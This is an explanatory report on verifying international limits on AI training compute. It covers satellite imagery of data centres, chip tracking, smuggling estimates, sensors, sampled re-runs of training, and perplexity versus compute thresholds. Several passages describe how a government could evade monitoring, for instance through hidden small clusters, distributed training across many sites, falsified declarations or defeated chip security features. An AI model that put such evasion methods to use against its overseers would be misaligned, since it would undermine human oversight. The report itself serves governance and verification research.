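The second case involved a legal limit. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image that October showed 12. Outsiders already knew where to look and caught the breach by counting large objects. Breaking a compute limit would involve nothing as easy to count.

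The Federation of American Scientists' analyst considers satellite images useful for following construction but poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because the buildings can look too generic. Ordinary images also can't show the chips inside. Thermal images might add evidence that a building is operating. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take them at a resolution of 3.5 metres, but the study did not test this.

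### Chinese sites

Satellites can also monitor countries that publish little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia building by building from October 2023. The researchers judged that buildings had started operating when they saw parked cars outside and signs of moving fans or water vapour above the cooling towers. They estimate that the campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 5 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

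Identifying the user is harder. A larger site in the same region has about 123,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) lists its chips as only "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Identifying the purpose is harder still, because a satellite could confirm that a building exists but not what its operator intends to do with it. TechNode (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek reportedly intends to use them for inference (running finished models for users) and has no current plans to train models on them.

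### The capacity that nobody has located

Epoch AI says its project started in November 2025 with 13 American sites. A year later it covered 99, mostly in the United States. The researchers estimate that these sites hold 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be between 30 and 79 per cent.

They can estimate what is missing from their list of data centres only because they also have figures for chip sales.

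The missing half may not be hidden, since Epoch concentrates on large sites opened since 2024. Governments could also find more than Epoch did, because they have better satellites and can demand electricity records. But most of the owners had no reason to hide their sites, and many had advertised their plans. A government breaking an agreement would have a reason to hide its sites.

Smaller sites are the main gap. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives a rough minimum of 100 megawatts for inclusion, with a lower minimum outside the United States. A site would need only about a third of that 100 megawatts to reach California's threshold in 100 days. Some large buildings are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious external fans.

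Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list electricity use, customs records, financial transactions and whistleblowers as sources of evidence governments could use besides satellite images. They think electricity data could reveal large violations but may be too coarse for smaller ones. Satellite images and electricity data would also tend to miss the same sites, since a small site has a small building and uses little electricity. Sales and customs records have different weaknesses.

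### Why track chips instead of buildings?

Scher and Thiergart think monitors should concentrate on AI chips. Their first reason is that a government could probably hide sites of about 5,000 chips. A site that size is harmless on its own, but not if it can work together with several others. At 6 megawatts, it is also smaller than many ordinary data centres. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts.

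They also point out that most data centres have little to do with AI. Other work accounted for more than 80 per cent of the industry's electricity use in 2024. Inspectors who visited every data centre would see much unrelated business, and sometimes classified government networks. Searching for chips instead reduces what Vaynman and Volpe call the problem of integration, because it exposes fewer unrelated secrets.

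Their third reason is that few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. Two or three companies supply most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that monitors would have to watch.

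Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Since 2022, 72 per cent of new capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

Under Scher and Thiergart's plan, inspectors would first count existing chips and then make sure, perhaps with cameras, that none left their declared sites. Later chips might report their own location, but this needs better protection against tampering. Factory records would cover new production. Monitors would still use satellites to watch data centre construction, but tracking chips would take priority.

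China's growing domestic chip industry is the weak point in tracking chips through suppliers' records. Iraq's foreign suppliers had records that the Iraqi government could not alter, but if Chinese companies design, make and install a chip, other countries may have no records of it. They would need access to the factories, which the Chinese government could refuse.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will then have 11 times as much usable memory and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, a combined gap of about a hundredfold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. But China's memory production is growing, and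 even 1 per cent of Nvidia's output is a large number of chips.

### What happened when America restricted chips

American export controls are the best available test of whether governments can keep track of chips. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's computing capacity and 3 per cent of the world's.

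Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing or been diverted, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. No court has established either claim, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

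The researchers discounted the total for such doubts, then increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. They assumed that investigators had discovered about a quarter of the trade, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If the known cases had brought 200,000 H100-equivalents into China, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent.

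The second method estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the amount each sold. It gave a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The sellers are fairly visible because reselling these chips is legal in China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. The rough agreement between Epoch's two methods is encouraging, but both rely partly on the same journalism.

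Trade statistics are another check, similar to UNSCOM's count of growth medium. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as officials in two countries classifying the same goods differently.

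Outsiders learned within about two years that a large number of chips had got past export controls, but they still don't know the number to within a factor of five, or where most of the chips are. Export controls are a hard test of detection in one respect, because China's government had not agreed to them and did not help enforce them. Violations of an agreement that China had signed should be easier to detect, unless the Chinese government itself was cheating.

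### Using chips in another country

A company can also use chips without possessing them. American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent computing capacity in foreign data centres, subject to some restrictions on users and purposes. An inspector could therefore have found every chip where its owner had declared it and still not known that a Chinese developer was using it.

The United States restricted this practice on 19 November 2026. A data centre now needs an American licence to use advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing capacity to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American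 companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, said the rule aims to stop anyone from getting around limits on chip shipments by using the chips remotely (BIS (2026)).

The rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works. To enforce it, officials will need to know who a data centre's customers are and who ultimately owns those customers, and most of that information will come from the data centre itself. American officials had the same difficulty with gain-of-function research, where the scientist supplied nearly all the evidence. They have more leverage over data centres than over a foreign laboratory that takes no American money, because data centres want to keep buying American chips.

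### How many chips might escape monitoring

Scher's personal guess, which is not based on a model, is that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher says nobody knows the number. The world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if 660,000 was 3 per cent of the total. Even at the top of Scher's range, monitors would account for about 98 per cent of them. The estimated number of chips smuggled into China is already higher than the top of the range, though inspectors with access to Chinese data centres would presumably find many of those.

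The range covers very different situations. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that all the chips work together at 40 per cent of full speed, as in a single well-run data centre, and that each needs 1.2 kilowatts.

| H100-equivalents outside monitoring | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | FLOP in 100 days | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 292 days | 3.4 × 10^25 | 12 megawatts |
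| 100,000 | 29 days | 3.4 × 10^26 | 120 megawatts |
| 500,000 | 6 days | 1.7 × 10^27 | 600 megawatts |

At the bottom of the range, a violator would need most of a year to reach California's threshold. At the top, they could pass it in a week, but would need about as much power as one of the five largest sites in the world. Scher expects the number of unmonitored chips to shrink as they wear out, but this would help only if monitors also kept track of new ones.

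### Training across many sites

A violator could spread the chips across several sites. In distributed training, separate groups of chips work on different parts of the data and regularly combine their results. The main technical obstacle is slow communication between sites, because chips in different cities exchange data much more slowly than chips in one building.

Companies already train large models across more than one site. Google did this with its early Gemini models, and Scher and Thiergart cite an outside estimate that one run used 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips, or roughly 49,000 to 78,000 chips. But Google had its own fast network between a few large data centres, so the run is weak evidence that thousands of small sites could train a frontier model over ordinary internet connections. Researchers had tried that only on a much smaller scale.

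Scher and Thiergart expect the technique to improve. Their example is a run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres. Even if this cost 30 per cent more than using a single site, a government determined to break an agreement could afford it. Monitors would then have to watch sites with 5,000 chips instead of 100,000.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, has proposed a much lower limit. Its draft agreement would require owners to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. One cluster of that size would need about 500 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the rule matters only if many of them can work together. Chips networked for a joint task would count as one cluster, but inspectors who found a single small site might be unable to prove that it belonged to a network.

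In April 2026 MIRI added a second limit, described in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). Owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips of the same speed can have different amounts of memory, so a cluster that stays under the first limit may exceed the second. According to MIRI, the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters and require five times as many sites, because each site could have fewer chips.

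These figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody had yet attempted. They could be wrong in either direction, especially if distributed training methods improve. The doubled cost seems less important than the extra sites, since a government that wanted a decisive advantage might be willing to pay it.

An operation spread across more sites is more likely to be discovered. Suppose that each site has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the operation, independently of the others. With 10,000 sites, the chance of discovery would be 63 per cent, and with 50,000 it would be over 99 per cent. MIRI expects such an operation to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and considers it impossible to guarantee that no technician would report it.

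The Soviet weapons programme gives some reason to doubt this calculation, because most of its huge staff kept silent. Like most of that staff, technicians who maintain computers may not know what their work is for. The sites' chances of exposure would then not be independent, and the true chance of discovery would be lower than the calculation suggests.

Such a low limit would also apply to many universities and small companies that will never train a frontier model, and inspectors would have to handle far more registrations and false alarms than if they watched only the largest data centres. MIRI chose its limits so that ordinary individuals would not break the rule by accident. Registration would give inspectors the location and size of each cluster, but they would still need a way to tell whether a cluster was serving customers or training a forbidden model.

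## Telling a forbidden training run from permitted computing

The chips in a data centre can serve customers one day and train a model the next, and the building looks the same from outside. Their power use roughly indicates which they are doing. But a compute limit allows training below the threshold, so an inspector also has to know how large a run is, and whether several small runs are part of a larger one.

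### What a verifier has to establish

Most plans start with declarations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that everyone who owns or uses a large cluster declare it and what it has been doing. A verifier would then check four claims:

1. The operator did the work it declared.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
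4. No undeclared cluster is big enough to matter.

A violator has to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as the weakest one. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 per cent of the time but a hidden site only 30 per cent of the time, a sensible violator would build a hidden site, and the chance of detection would be about 30 per cent however good the checks on known data centres were.

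The plan covers work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Excluding smaller jobs limits government intrusion but also leaves out some potentially dangerous uses of a finished model.

Some companies already publish a little of what a declaration would contain. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes figures on how the company divides its computing capacity. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures, with access similar to that of its own risk staff. All of this is voluntary, so a company with something to hide could decline.

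### A month's accounts

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could do 257 × 10^24 operations in a 30-day month at full speed. Sensors suggest they averaged 40 per cent of full speed. The operator has declared three kinds of work, and the verifier has checked all three. The figures for the work are invented for this example.

| Item | Amount (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Work the chips did, according to the sensors | 103 |
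| Declared: serving customers | 60 |
| Declared: a permitted training run | 25 |
| Declared: other research and testing | 10 |
| Unexplained remainder | 8 |

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is 100 in these units, so one month's remainder of 8 is well below it. But a training run can last longer than a month. If the same amount went missing every month, the operator could reach the threshold in just over a year, and ten such data centres working together could reach it in six weeks. The verifier therefore has to add up the remainders over time and across sites.

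Measurement error matters even more. If the sensors could be wrong by 10 per cent either way, the true remainder could be anywhere from zero to about 18, and at 18 a month the operator would need less than six months. Without sensors, the verifier would know only the chips' theoretical maximum of 257 and would have to trust the operator's claim that idle time or inefficiency accounted for the rest.

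The sensors would record power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Baker and colleagues list three signs of hidden work: declared jobs seem to take longer than they should, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of the readings doesn't match those jobs. One sensor per chip would give the smallest errors but would require making and installing millions of devices, while one per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

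An operator who knows what the verifier is counting can overstate the declared work until it accounts for all the computing used, as UNSCOM suspected Iraq of doing with its growth medium. The reliability of the accounts therefore depends on how well the verifier checks each entry.

### Re-running a sample of the work

A verifier could check an entry by repeating part of the computation it records. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. With two consecutive copies, the training code and the data used between them, the verifier can rerun that stretch of training from the first copy and see whether it produces the second. The match will be approximate, because chips round numbers slightly differently and these differences build up.

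Random sampling keeps the cost down. If 5 per cent of the stretches in a declared run were false, re-running 60 of them, chosen at random, would turn up at least one false stretch 95 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

If only half a per cent were false, the same 60 checks would find a false one just 26 per cent of the time. Missing falsification on that scale is less worrying, because it would free very little capacity for a forbidden run. Hiding a large run in one data centre's accounts means falsifying a large part of them.

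The calculation assumes that a false stretch always fails the test. Researchers have found that a dishonest operator might produce records that pass without doing the computation, and further tests would have to detect such records. Baker and colleagues regard this as an open problem. Until somebody solves it, the 95 per cent figure is an upper limit.

Running a model for customers is harder to check than training one, because the verifier needs stored questions and answers to re-run, and these contain customers' private information. Ordinary scientific computing needs checking too, or an operator could label a training run as a weather simulation. A few kinds of work are easier to check. For example, a verifier can confirm almost at once from the output of cryptocurrency mining that the computer did the work.

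No company would hand a rival government its model, data and code, because they are the most valuable things it owns. The usual solution is a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers in a building that both sides control. The verifier supplies and guards the machines, so the test results are reliable. The inspected side guards the doors and communication lines, so only an agreed amount of information leaves, perhaps just "pass" or "fail".

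### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that using several together would compensate for failures in any one of them.

| Layer | What it could show | Does it exist today? | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which model, data and code a chip ran | In limited versions that attackers can probably defeat | More secure chip designs, and perhaps new chips |
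| Devices that copy traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Not as a tested system | Suitable devices and ways to analyse the traffic; the strongest version needs redesigned networking hardware |
| Sensors, combined with re-running | Whether declared work is real and accounts for the chips' activity | Partly; the analysis has unsolved problems | Tests for faked records, trusted clusters, tamper-proof enclosures |
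| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and choose to report | Yes, in other fields | Relatively little preparation |
| Interviews with employees | What employees reveal, including by contradicting one another | Yes, in other fields | Relatively little preparation |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepted messages reveal | Yes | Other countries need a reason to believe it |

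The chip's records would be the most direct evidence. A security feature called secure boot prevents a chip from running unapproved basic software, and the approved software could log each job and sign the log with a secret key that the operator cannot read. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties use their secret information in one program without revealing it to each other. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a trial with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

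A government trying to cheat would be a much tougher opponent than anyone in that trial. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and in 2024 Intel reported 55 weaknesses in comparable Intel and AMD technologies. Designers often cannot fix such flaws once a chip has been made. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

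Devices attached to existing chips avoid some of these difficulties. Their makers can design them for security alone, and both sides can take apart random samples. But the inspected side will worry that a device could spy on its data centre or sabotage it, and the verifier will worry that the operator has tampered with the device. The devices also infer a chip's activity from outside, which is less exact than reading the chip's own log, so they suit a rule that tolerates some unexplained computing.

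Inspectors would still have to visit to open some of the sealed devices, check the chips against the declared inventory, and look for hidden rooms while a data centre is under construction. Cameras could record any chips being removed. An inspector beside a server can see that it is there and switched on, but not what it is computing. The logs would need to start before the limit takes effect because, like UNSCOM's cameras in Iraq, they could not show earlier work.

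People who work on a model know far more about it than a visitor does. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. Evading the technical layers would also require accomplices, for instance to alter a chip design, and any of them might talk. But the number of people who know may fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

The six layers may not all be independent. The three that rely on people could all fail for the same reason, as they largely did in the Soviet weapons programme. The technical layers mostly have different weaknesses from the human ones, so combining the two kinds matters more than the total number of layers.

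### How long it would take

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, estimates that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. One way would be to install special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by all parties, where they could run tests on confidential material.

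The estimate is more credible because the report makes pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss, that training methods improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty covers even that work. The five-year figure is still a judgement about hardware that nobody has installed at scale, and the five years begin only when governments start the effort.

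Baker and colleagues describe the remaining work similarly. They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but expect that violators could get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress. The two reports' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they share an author, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher.

An agreement signed next year would therefore have to rely at first on employees, intelligence agencies, company records and the visible signs of data centres. These sources could expose a large, careless violation, but they would be much less reliable for detecting one that a government had planned well.

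### Daley's feedback loop

Better technology might not bring governments closer to an agreement. Daley argues that the problems of verification are linked, so solving one can make another worse.

The loop begins when a government fears that monitoring data will reveal more than compliance. Even confirmations of compliance that include no other details could show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Chip failure records could show how reliable a country's computing capacity would be in a crisis. The government therefore shares less data, which leaves the other side with more doubt. Opponents of the agreement on that side use the doubt to demand stricter inspection, which makes the inspected government more afraid of spying.

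Better AI analysis can find a violation in sparser data, but it can also extract more secrets from the same data. The other side may keep the records and analyse them years later with systems that don't exist yet, so a cautious government has to consider the most damaging use that could ever be made of what it discloses today. Daley writes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement".

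As a remedy, Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the system separates the answer about compliance from everything else it could reveal. The inspected government would have to be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on, because a promise by inspectors to ignore what they shouldn't have seen would not be enough. Testers would measure how much information leaks when somebody asks many questions or combines the answers with satellite images and job advertisements.

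Researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six small verification tasks. Daley considers it a conjecture that the approach would work for a whole regime against a hostile state, and expects it to slow the loop but not end it.

Optimists reply that how much an inspected party must reveal to assure others depends on how the verification is designed. Harack and colleagues point out that strangers on the internet already use cryptography to verify one another's claims, and they believe that similar methods can verify computing on a very large scale while protecting everyone's secrets. A data centre differs in this respect from a missile base, where an inspector cannot look for a forbidden weapon without seeing the base.

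If 200 data centres each sent the verifier one "pass" or "fail" a month, the verifier would receive 200 bits a month, about as much as 25 letters of text. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, so copying it out through these reports would take more than 3 billion years.

The optimists therefore have a good answer to the fear of theft, provided that the hardware does what both sides think it does. Their answer to Daley's main concern is weaker, because even a few bits can reveal a lot. A single "fail" from a data centre used by an intelligence agency could show a rival where to look.

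Monitoring commercial data centres would add relatively little to what a rival knows, because satellite images and company announcements already reveal much about them. It would add more at military and intelligence computing sites. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would help if governments were willing to keep their largest clusters purely civilian.

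Daley bases the loop on the history of arms control, and no AI agreement has yet tested it. Governments could test parts of it before an agreement by trying out candidate verification systems together and measuring what violations they detect and how much sensitive information they leak. Scientists from rival states did similar work on detecting nuclear tests, which later shaped the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That took two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

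Even a leakproof verification system works only if governments agree to it. A government that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to give its rival early warning, regardless of what inspectors can see.

### Counting computation

All these methods assume that the rule limits something worth limiting. Total training computation has the advantage that a verifier can estimate it in two ways. The sensors give one figure. The declaration gives another, through a common rule of thumb:

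training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words in the training data. A model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token, trained on 33 trillion tokens, needs about 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under California's threshold. If the sensors recorded twice that, the operator would need to explain the difference.

The rule of thumb covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers to problems. Whoever sets a limit must specify whether to add the computing used in the two stages. A model that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP in pretraining and 3 × 10^25 FLOP in reinforcement learning is over the threshold only if the two are added. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of its time producing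 answers in both.

Training computation is only a proxy for a model's ability, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. A finished model can also do new things if it spends longer computing each answer, with no new training run to detect. Daley accepts training computation as a near-term target because a large run is visible before the model is ready, but doesn't expect it to remain a good target.

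### Perplexity as an alternative

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers measure the model instead, comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to capability, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

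For each token in a test text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If the tokens that really came next had been given probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a lower loss means lower perplexity and better prediction. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

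According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If those losses use natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which would be a probability of about 50 per cent.

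Developers would commit to stop at an agreed level until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Such a limit could apply very soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one, which is far less time than the monitoring hardware needs.

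The acceleration may be partly an artefact. OpenAI measured its models on a small sample of its own unpublished code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has questioned the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is an artefact but considers it possible.

The one clear advantage of perplexity over computation is that it measures the result of training. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the operations, a compute limit becomes looser but a perplexity limit does not.

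### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

Its main defect is that it misses everything a model learns after pretraining. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives figures for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

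| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which was more capable on this index. The index is Anthropic's own, but OpenAI's curve supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training.

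Kaplan also objects that developers can change a model's perplexity without changing what it can do, by organising the training or formatting the test differently. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because the formula takes the logarithm of zero. An auditor would notice that trick at once but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that its developer had disguised.

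Kaplan also objects that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and that this may be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays a related concern from Anthropic that companies could use the time before a limit rises to find better ways to train, then advance very quickly once it does.

Comparing companies is also difficult, though this problem is probably solvable. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. The companies also divide text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 130 tokens with a loss of 0.80 each, and another's splits it into 160 with a loss of 0.65 each. Both have a total loss of 104, so they predict the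 passage equally well, but the second appears much closer to a limit on loss per token. Using a shared test text and scoring per word or per character would mostly solve this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily provide the text.

These objections rule out using perplexity alone, but not using it alongside other measures. Larsen and colleagues would welcome a perplexity limit even as proposed, if a reasonable third party judged compliance. Kaplan prefers to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination would track the danger more closely than either perplexity or computation, but it would also give negotiators more definitions to argue about and developers more scores to manipulate.

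Pachocki's essay names no one to judge compliance. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, but their essay names no outside verifier either, so readers have to trust that the pause happened. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan did bring up outside checks, including evaluators who would work inside the companies.

An evaluator with a secret test text and a trusted cluster could measure the perplexity of any model a company handed over, but the company might hand over a weaker model and keep a better one. To rule that out, the evaluator would have to account for the company's computing and show that too little was left to train a second model.

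## What falling training costs do to a compute threshold

To show that a company has too little computing power left to train a second model, an evaluator must know how much such a model needs. That amount falls every year as developers find more efficient ways to train. A threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP therefore allows better models each year, and a hidden cluster that is too small to train a dangerous model today may be able to train one within a few years.

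### Record runs cost more, fixed abilities cost less

Developers spend more on their largest training runs every year, even though reaching any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. In figures updated in November 2026, Epoch AI found that since 2020 the computation used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year (90 per cent range 4× to 6×) and the cost of training them 3.5× a year. The largest run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times California's threshold.

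Training computation grew 5× a year while its cost grew 3.5×, so each dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computation as the year before. That is close to the long-run rate of 1.5× in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) and slightly above the 1.3× that Scher and Thiergart use.

Better training methods cut costs much faster than better chips do. Suppose that each year chips deliver 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, and better methods cut the computation a model needs by two-thirds. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $22 million in a year, and chips would account for roughly a quarter of the fall on a logarithmic scale. If methods cut the computation by nine-tenths instead, the cost would be under $7 million and the chips' share about 15 per cent. The rate at which methods improve therefore matters more than the rate at which chips do, but it is harder to measure.

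### How fast training methods improve

The standard estimate used to be that algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year, meaning that the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third each year. It came from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which examined models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining. Newer estimates are mostly higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of ability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

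ability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much ability rises with computation when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168. The computation needed for a fixed ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, which is estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Using one family at a time gives yearly gains of 4×, 5× or 20×.

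A more direct method is to pick a level of ability and record the smallest training run that has reached it so far. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) did this for models released between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16× a year across levels, and by 57× in an average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most. Results for individual levels ranged from 2× to 30,000×. These are unreliable because one early model that used compute wastefully, or one wrong estimate of a later run's size, can change a result enormously.

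A commenter on Scher's post called the method unreliable for this reason, but still predicted that the training computation needed for one level of ability would fall about 13× over the following year. Scher had predicted 20×. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba also fit a fast rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training computation, which would be a fall of roughly 40× a year. Scher chose the pair partly because both were unusually efficient, so they show what good developers can do rather than what is typical.

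*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates the progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies. Across 809 models, shared progress cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. The smallest run by a major developer that reached one modest score shrank more than shared progress alone would explain, 50-fold in about two years, because the best companies also had their own techniques. At 40 per cent of full speed, the earlier run would have taken 16 H100s more than seven months, and the later one would have taken a single H100 about ten weeks.

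Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of this evidence and gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model of test scores | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues | Smallest run at each level | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher | Smallest run at each level | 16× or 57× | 2× to 30,000× |
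| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress only | about 3× | not given by year |
| Epoch AI | Judgement from several studies | 10× | 2× to 50× |

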